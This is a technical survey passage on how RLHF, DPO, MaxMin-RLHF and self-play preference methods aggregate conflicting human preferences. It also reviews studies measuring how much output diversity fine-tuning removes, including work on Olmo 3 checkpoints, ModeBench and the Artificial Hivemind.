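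If people prefer one option to another by 60% to 40% and β = 0.1, the minority's option would have to be 58 times as likely as the majority's before fine-tuning for the two to be equally likely afterwards.

The formula extends to more than two outputs if a single set of scores fits all the votes. An output's vote share then becomes the share of people who like it best. In the paper's hypothetical survey on reducing income inequality, 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. At β = 0.1, with equal starting probabilities, the trained model would recommend a higher minimum wage more than 99.9% of the time. When groups have conflicting rankings, as in the X, Y, Z example, no single set of scores fits the votes, and it is safer to rely on the Borda result.

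### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training makes a model virtually disregard minority preferences. The paper calls this a bias of the algorithm because it would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. Better sampling of raters can correct biased data, but it doesn't change the policy the penalised objective is designed to reach.

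Xiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reference policy. At β = 1, the vote shares enter the formula unchanged but are multiplied by the reference probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. If the reference policy favours apples by 80 to 20, the optimal policy chooses apples 90% of the time. If it favours oranges by 80 to 20, the optimal policy chooses apples only 37% of the time. An option that the reference policy never produces stays at zero whatever the vote. In an appendix, they add that a β below 1 amplifies the majority even when the reference policy is neutral.

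They argue that stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target itself is biased. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same family doesn't remove it either. They propose a different penalty, designed to make the optimal policy match the reward model's preference shares.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence that reference policies are lopsided is less convincing. They generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B, a language model, and compared the probabilities of the two texts. One text was often far more likely than the other, and they suggest this may be partly because longer texts have much lower probabilities. But a policy can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so the probabilities of two exact texts don't show how often it expresses each opinion.

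Tests that count opinions find very concentrated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had a model answer 20 survey questions as each of five personas, 50 times per persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations of question and persona, the model gave the same answer every time. A persona may reasonably have a settled opinion, but the model also gave a single answer in over 94% of calls when the target was a spread of answers. These results describe a model after training, so they can't show how much of the concentration came from pooling preferences.

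### When a policy should reproduce vote shares

Xiao and colleagues treat any departure from people's preference shares as a bias. Whether it is one depends on what people are voting about.

Suppose 40% of raters get the correct dose of a medicine wrong. A policy that reproduced their vote would recommend the wrong dose 40% of the time, so amplifying the majority makes sense here. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if their errors aren't independent and 60% of them share the same misconception, training at β = 0.1 would put the wrong dose in 98% of answers.

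In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to combine annotators' judgements depends on their role. Reducing their votes to one answer can be justified when they provide evidence about a fact. But if they provide evidence about community standards, such as whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable, a developer should keep the percentage who gave each answer, because the spread of opinion is what the developer is trying to measure.

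Annotators may also be applying the developer's own standards to new cases. Coyne puts the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues in this category, because they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement. In such cases, disagreement counts as noise, and a policy that follows the majority does what its developers wanted. On political controversies, Coyne would let a representative group of annotators decide. But that group might reasonably decide by majority rule, so giving it authority doesn't necessarily mean the policy should reproduce its vote shares.

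If the choice of route is a matter of taste, 60% of users prefer the direct route (D), and the robot doesn't know who it is serving, always taking D gives 60% of users their favourite. Mixing the routes 60–40 gives a randomly chosen user their favourite only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the same point about a biased coin. The best guess is always the more likely side, but a model that always gives that guess misrepresents the coin's probabilities.

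Variety is more useful when people see several outputs. In three draws from a 60–40 mix, someone from the minority has a 78% chance of seeing their favourite at least once. With the 98–2 policy, the chance is 5%. Reproducing the shares also makes sense when the outputs are supposed to represent a population, as in a simulated survey.

Matching the overall shares of opinion isn't enough to represent each group accurately. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split but misrepresents both groups.

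They also describe two ways of respecting disagreement that don't require random answers. A model can set out the range of views in one response, or follow a perspective the user specifies. A robot that asks users which route they prefer could serve both groups better than any fixed mixture.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

If one policy has to serve everyone, developers can change how they combine the groups' rewards. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximising the expected reward of whichever group does worst:

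$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where *r*ᵤ is the reward model for group *u*. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a policy by how well its worst-off person does.

Their argument against a single reward model begins with what they call an impossibility result. They compare a policy trained on pooled preferences with one trained for a particular group, and measure both by that group's own penalised reward. The shortfall is at least

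$$C\,\frac{\varepsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2},$$

where η*ᵤ* is the group's share of the feedback, ε*ᵤ* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *C* collects terms that depend on the models. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences.

This shows that a pooled reward can't fully satisfy a distinctive group. But any single policy, including the max-min policy, has a similar problem when groups want different things.

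The method first has to find the groups, because the data may not identify them. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. In the simulated preference data, 80% of the feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but left them long. The max-min version made them both positive and short. Pooling can therefore leave a minority's preference unmet even when it is compatible with the majority's.

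Larger tests used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. When the same two groups were equal in size, it predicted 66.8% and 70.4% of their choices, respectively.

The researchers then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The table gives the policies' win rates, judged by the preferences of the group that was outnumbered in the ten-to-one condition.

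| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, 1:1 data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF does best in every row, but the group reward models came from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 column. Balancing the data produces much of the improvement, including about three-quarters or more of it for P2 and P3. The remaining gains are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

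Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority in the training data. Their alternative learns traits the groups share instead of fitting entirely separate reward models, and it improves win rates by up to 20%.

In the four-route example without a KL penalty, always taking D gives ranker 1 a reward of 1 and ranker 2 a reward of 0.8. If the policy takes D with probability *q* and A otherwise, ranker 1 gets 0.8 + 0.2*q* and ranker 2 gets 1 − 0.2*q*. The lower of the two rewards is highest at *q* = 0.5, where both are 0.9. The max-min policy therefore keeps both clean routes, and the average over all users falls by only 0.02.

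The max-min rule doesn't use the 60–40 split. It would still give an even mix if ranker 2 represented 1% of the users, so it doesn't reproduce vote shares. The rule also compares reward levels between groups, but comparison data don't determine those levels. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores doesn't change how well they fit its choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. The result therefore depends on how developers put the groups' scores on a common scale.

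The max-min rule also doesn't reward variety in itself. If the robot had a fifth route that both rankers scored at 0.95, the max-min policy would take that route every time and drop both D and A. Although the rule no longer averages over people, each group's reward is still an average over outputs.

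## How much variety fine-tuning removes, and whether it matters

Theory explains why training can concentrate a policy on a few outputs, but not how much variety real models have lost or at which stage of training they lost it. Researchers measure this by sampling many answers to the same prompt from a model at different points in training. The result depends heavily on what they count as a difference between two answers.

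### Four measures of variety

Suppose a model gives three answers to a request for directions: "Turn left at the church", "At the chapel, take a left" and "Turn right at the church". The first two mean almost the same thing in different words. The first and third differ by a single word but send the traveller in opposite directions.

The simplest measures count distinct word sequences. The two church answers contain ten words, six different, which gives a score of 0.6. The two left turns score 0.73, or eight out of eleven. Longer texts reuse more words, so a measure called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the count by the number of different sequences that a random draw from the vocabulary would produce. It averages the result over sequences of one to five tokens.

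Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. If the pairwise similarities among three answers are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average distance is 0.2. Embeddings depend strongly on topic, so "turn left" and "turn right" can end up close together.

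A measure of logical contradiction would separate those two. For each pair of texts, a classifier estimates the probability that one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The pair's score is 1 plus the probability of contradiction minus the probability of implication, and the measure is the average score over all pairs. A pair with a 90% chance of implication and no chance of contradiction scores 0.1. If those probabilities are swapped, the pair scores 1.9, and unrelated texts score about 1.

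The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of different outputs. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16. Four answers that form two unrelated pairs of identical texts score 2, but if three are identical and one is unrelated, the score is 1.75. To calculate it, researchers put the similarities between all *K* outputs in a matrix, divide by *K*, find the eigenvalues λᵢ and compute

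$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 different outputs.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses all four measures and finds that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, the EAD score rose from 0.23 for a base model to 0.80 for the fully trained version, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would therefore suggest that training had increased variety. Repetition within a story also lowers EAD, so some of the rise may come from stories that repeat themselves less.

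### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared the stages of training. Models trained with RLHF handled inputs unlike the training data better than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. But RLHF also made outputs less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts.

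Later studies disagreed about whether DPO, the reward-based step or supervised fine-tuning was responsible for the loss of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, namely the spread of the model's next-token predictions and the spread of its finished outputs.

Karouzos and colleagues could follow the process more closely because the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a checkpoint after every stage. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks and drew 16 answers to each prompt. The checkpoints belong to three lines of training that start from one base model:

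- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- Instruct went through the same three stages, but its supervised data came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions.

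The table shows how much of the base model's average embedding distance each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for much of the loss that people often blame on preference training. In the Think line, the reference policy for DPO had already lost most of the base model's variety. DPO can still have a large effect when there is variety left to remove. It removed about 37% of the variety the Instruct model had before it, compared with about 11% for Think. On two sets of news summaries, the Instruct model lost 53 and 44 points during DPO.

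Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training data. Two teachers with similar habits produce a narrow set of examples, and a model that imitates them becomes narrow too. The comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because Instruct's supervised training started from the model that Think's supervised stage produced. The 38-point loss is what remained after Instruct had regained some of the variety Think had lost. This suggests that broader data can reverse part of the narrowing, but it doesn't show how much variety the same data would have preserved if training had started from the base model.

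The RL-Zero result also needs care, because the six versions kept their variety but didn't improve much on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They answered 50–61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. However, one version, trained with rewards for following instructions, improved from 45% to 60% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey requirements such as a word limit. Its answers also became slightly more varied, even when counting only the correct ones.

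Variety fell most on some of the tasks where people disagree. On PRISM, which includes questions about values and contested topics, both Think and Instruct kept 22% of the base model's embedding distance. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or inconsistency.

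### Lost variety and lost error

Some of the lost variety may have been errors, like the clumsy driving in the four-route example. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the fall in embedding distance among all answers and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. On IFEval, 83% of the fall remained among correct answers, so most of it did not come from removing errors. The proportion was 57–64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval, a programming test.

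For MBPP, another programming test, they report that 38% of the narrowing was genuine, but their detailed results suggest a higher figure. From the base model to the final Think model, the distance between answers fell from 0.291 to 0.089 for all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 for correct ones. The second fall is 65% of the first. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62%, which leaves 38%, so the reported figure may be the share that came from removing errors.

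Another reason these percentages are rough is that the averages for different models come from different sets of problems. The calculation covers only problems for which a model gave at least two correct answers, and the base model solves fewer problems than the trained ones.

Embedding distance may also miss differences between programs that do the same job. When the researchers compared code structure, the distance between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. Some of the lost variety was therefore in how the models wrote working programs.

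Because stories have no correct answer, Karouzos and colleagues used a language model to compare them in pairs. It chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for 16 stories written from one prompt. Someone who wants one story is therefore much better off with the trained model, while someone who wants 16 to choose from gets better stories but far fewer kinds. Each comparison covered only two stories, never both from the same trained model, so the results couldn't reflect this loss of variety.

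The RL-Zero models kept almost all the variety in their stories but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. Nothing in RL-Zero's training rewarded good storytelling, so this result doesn't prove that better stories must be more alike.

Better quality can increase useful variety. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found preference-tuned models to be more varied when only high-quality outputs count. Suppose a base model writes two good stories out of 16, each of a different kind, while a tuned model writes 16 good stories of three kinds. The tuned model's stories are more alike on average, but they give a reader three good kinds to choose from instead of two.

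### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Variety has a practical use when a program can check answers, because a model can try many times and keep any answer that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

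*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. The paper also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concluded that this kind of training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new ways of reasoning.

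Later work disputes how general the limit is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when training follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes diversity collapse to updates on problems the model could already solve. On both accounts, the choice and order of training problems could determine whether reinforcement learning extends a model's range or only narrows it.

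Correct final answers are also imperfect evidence of ability. If the answer to a problem is a small whole number, a weak model can reach it by luck in several hundred attempts. Pass@k at a large *k* therefore counts lucky guesses along with solutions the model rarely finds.

The Olmo 3 results show that less varied answers don't always mean a lower pass@k. On a set of geometry problems, pass@16 was 50% for the base model, 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. Both trained models had learned from other models' answers, so this fits the claim about distillation. However, sixteen attempts are too few to test what happens at a large *k*, and some of the geometry test overlapped with the training data. A trained model that does worse on a single attempt can also do better over 16, as Instruct did against Think on HumanEval (81% to 88% on one attempt, 98% to 96% over 16).

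Pass@k can't show how many different correct solutions a model knows, because finding one is enough. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that even counting the different correct answers in a sample can mislead. A model that is right more often has more chances to show a rare solution. They propose measuring the probability that two correct answers use different solutions:

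$$1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

where *q*_c is the share of correct answers that use solution *c*.

A hypothetical model is right 20% of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Training makes it right 90% of the time, but nine out of ten correct answers now use the same solution. In eight attempts, the expected number of different correct solutions rises from 1.14 to 1.53, while the chance that two correct answers differ falls from 50% to 18%.

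d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure this. Its tasks range from colouring a network to writing Python code, and a program checks whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task using three reinforcement learning methods. In 14 of the 15 combinations, correct answers became less varied. In the Python tasks, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

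On the three easier levels, seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave correct answers 99% of the time, but two correct answers used different solutions only 23% of the time. That second figure was 57% for the most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, although it answered only 27% of the problems correctly. On Python tasks with several hundred possible solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four even in 512 attempts. The tests didn't include earlier checkpoints of the leading models, so they can't show how much of this lack of variety came from fine-tuning.

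ModeBench also counts every valid solution as a separate mode, even if a user would see no reason to prefer one over another. A second valid way to colour a network may matter only if the first breaks some requirement the user forgot to mention.

### The case for consistent answers

For many tasks, one dependable answer is better than several varied ones. Someone who asks for a sum or a medicine dose usually sees a single reply and may have no way to check it. Consistency also matters when people expect equal treatment, as when two applicants ask the same question about a public benefit.

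Karouzos and colleagues' results show how much reliability can matter. On GSM8K, the base model was right on 56% of first attempts and Think on 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model to 80%, still below Think's score with a single answer. The same method added only 0.4 points to Think's score because its 16 answers to a question were nearly always the same.

Of two equally accurate models, the more varied one gained more from voting. A version of RL-Zero solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, as did Think with its written reasoning switched off. Voting raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to the greater variety among its correct answers. But voting also depends on how widely the wrong answers are scattered, since a common mistake can outvote the correct answer.

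On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority voting lowered Think's score from 8.6% to 6.9% and the base model's from 10.0% to 8.6%. Since the base model's score also fell, fine-tuning didn't create this problem.

### Similar answers from different models

Narrowing could affect more people if different companies' models settled on the same answers, because switching models would then help little. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied this by collecting 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The requests came from a collection of about 26,000 written by real chatbot users. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

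Some answers matched word for word. Two versions of the Qwen model, asked for a motto about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, most fell into two groups, a large one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

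In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models and also examined answers from 43 of the original models. Of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. So the answers were heavily concentrated, but describing them as two groups was wrong. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tested.

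Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline used for the similarity scores. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks next to the figure of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original comparison suggests. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself says that unrelated pairs aren't a matched baseline.

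Neither team has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do so as often as the models do. The studies also compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of similar training data.

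*Artificial Hivemind* reports 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and language models used as judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer they preferred, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A policy trained on these models' scores could stop producing answers that many people like.

### Chatbots compared with web search

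In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used web pages as a baseline. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, broke the answers into about 70 million factual claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of different claims, which equals the actual count if every claim is equally common and is lower if a few dominate.

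Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic against 3,110 for search, which made search 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%.

In every model family except Qwen, newer models made more varied claims than older ones. Smaller models also made more varied claims than larger ones, and giving models web pages to draw on raised the effective number of claims by about 70%. All the models had already been fine-tuned, so the study doesn't measure how much variety fine-tuning removed.

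More varied claims aren't necessarily better. Wright and colleagues didn't measure whether the claims were true, and a search can return false pages as well as useful ones. They did find a systematic gap in the answers' coverage of local knowledge. For topics tied to five of the eight countries they checked, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. No country showed a statistically significant difference in the other direction.

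### Asking for what is missing

Lost variety matters less if users can get it back by asking. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The rewordings also produced many more answers that the researchers couldn't classify, and nobody tested whether the metaphors were good.

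Karouzos and colleagues tried removing the written reasoning that Think normally produces before it answers. They report that this restored no variety on any task, but in their detailed results the final model's embedding distance roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so removing the reasoning was not much of a remedy.

For questions about values, it matters whether a model can still argue for a view it doesn't favour by default. Dierking and colleagues tested this by training three language models on everyday decisions in which cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group, conflict. Each run rewarded only one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

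They also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. It refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of them. The effect appeared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF. With DPO and RLHF, it was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows what such training can do and doesn't describe any model in public use. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be useful when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. In their experiments, extra training on recognising which answer matched which view restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

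## What self-play on preferences keeps and what it drops

A reward model gives each output a single score, and those scores have to account for everyone's choices. Self-play on preferences drops that requirement and works directly with comparisons, training a policy to produce outputs that people prefer to the policy's other outputs. It can therefore represent some disagreements that no set of scores can express, but the policy can still put all its probability on the output that a majority prefers.

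### The preference game

Self-play starts from a preference function, *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′), which gives the share of people who prefer output *y* to output *y*′. The two shares for any pair add up to 1, so an output compared with itself gets 1/2. Developers can train a model that takes both outputs as input and predicts these shares. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that its predictions therefore depend much less on which other outputs people compared than a reward model's do.

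One policy's win rate against another is the average over pairs of their outputs:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

Now imagine a game in which each of two players chooses a policy. Each policy produces an output, a randomly chosen person picks the better one, and each player wants to win as often as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another policy. Both players face the same options, so the same policy can serve for both:

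$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No rival beats this policy more than half the time. Another name for it is the minimax winner.

In the four-route example, the clean direct route D beats the clean detour A in 60% of comparisons, and both always beat the clumsy routes. A policy that always takes D therefore wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. Any policy that sometimes takes A loses to the always-D policy more often than it wins, so the equilibrium is to always take D.

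### One policy playing against itself

Training two models against each other takes a lot of memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one model is enough. If both players start with the same policy and follow the same update rule, they remain identical, so there is no need to train the second. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

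1. Draw a trajectory from the current policy.
2. Compare it with a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100 of them, and calculate how often it wins.
3. Use this win rate as the trajectory's reward, divided equally among its steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and replace the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one.

For language models, the algorithm has to sample several answers to each prompt and compare them with one another, because a queue would mix answers to different prompts.

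The reward changes during training because it depends on what the policy currently produces. With all four routes at 25%, D wins 77.5% of its comparisons, A 72.5%, d 27.5% and a 22.5%. Both clean routes become more likely at first. Eventually the clumsy routes disappear and only D and A remain. If the policy takes each half the time, D wins 55% and A wins 45%. D's lead is ten percentage points for any mix of the two, so A's probability keeps falling until it is almost zero.

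Two related methods are easy to confuse with SPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a method with the same full name, which they abbreviate to SPPO. It is designed for fine-tuning language models and replaces the reinforcement learning step with a regression. In each round, it trains the new policy to satisfy, approximately,

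$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where η sets the size of the update. Answers that win more than half their comparisons become more likely, and the rest become less likely. SPO and SPPO aim at the equilibrium of the same game.

Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al.) adds a KL penalty to the game. In its main version, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The penalty changes the equilibrium, so the resulting policy can be more varied than that of SPO or SPPO.

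### When the equilibrium is mixed

Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Two-thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X. No reward function fits these majorities, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y a higher score than Z, and Z a higher score than X. A policy that always gives the same answer loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the others. The self-play equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third.

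If the groups differ in size, the probabilities change, but they don't match the groups' shares. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the equilibrium gives 60% to X, 10% to Y and 30% to Z. Z gets three times as much as Y, although fewer people rank Z first, because each answer's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. X beats Y by 30 points (65% to 35%), while Z beats X by only 10 (55% to 45%).

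Once a group exceeds 50%, its favourite answer beats both others and gets all the probability. In social choice theory, an answer that beats every other one by a majority is a Condorcet winner. When there is one, it is the only equilibrium.

This can be harsh on the minority. In the earlier example, where 60% of people rank the answers X–Y–Z and 40% rank them Y–Z–X, the Borda count favours Y. Self-play chooses X every time, which is the majority's favourite but the answer the other 40% like least. Swamy and colleagues' statement that the minimax winner never "makes a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy" fairly describes the three-way cycle, but not this example.

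Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of almost equal size form a cycle. If the groups' shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, while maximising a fitted reward selects only one answer. A slight shift in group sizes can switch the reward-based policy completely to another answer but barely changes the equilibrium.

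With only two options, self-play is as abrupt as maximising a reward. If support for D fell from 51% to 49%, the equilibrium would switch from always choosing D to always choosing A. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because, when the population is evenly split, a tiny error in the scores can leave half of it dissatisfied. A tiny error in the preference function would have the same effect on self-play.

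How often this matters depends on how common cycles are. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built preference tables from human ratings in HelpSteer, each covering four answers to one prompt. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order, so about 2% were cyclic. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness, which makes cycles more likely. But the tables don't record how a population would vote, and cycles could be more common with more answers or more divided raters.

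### Why games don't reproduce vote shares

The game can use payoffs other than the raw share of votes. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study what happens when the payoff is Ψ(*P*(*y* ≻ *y*′)) for some function Ψ. They prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner, where one exists, if and only if

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

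The payoff therefore doesn't need to measure the size of a majority accurately. If it treats wins and losses correctly in this sense, D still gets all the probability, whether D has 51% of the vote or 99%.

When no output beats all the others, the relevant group is the Smith set, the smallest set of outputs whose members all beat everything outside it. In the three-way cycle, it contains all three answers. A game is Smith consistent if its equilibrium uses only outputs from this set. Shi and colleagues show that, for payoffs continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency requires a further condition, Ψ(*t*) + Ψ(1 − *t*) = 2Ψ(1/2). Smith-consistent games also have a mixed equilibrium whenever the Smith set has more than one member, provided no pair is tied. Some preference models used in practice don't guarantee that a pair's two shares add up to 1, so they may break the condition on payoffs.

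Smith consistency can preserve variety only among outputs in the Smith set. In the four-route example, that set contains only D, so A gets no probability even though everyone thinks it is a good route. Chen and colleagues point out that Smith consistency also doesn't guarantee that every output in the set gets some probability.

Shi and colleagues also consider preference matching, which requires the policy to reproduce a target such as people's vote shares. This conflicts with always selecting a Condorcet winner, because matching a 60–40 vote requires giving the less popular response a 40% probability. They prove that even without the Condorcet requirement, no smooth payoff that developers could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching the target. This holds even when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

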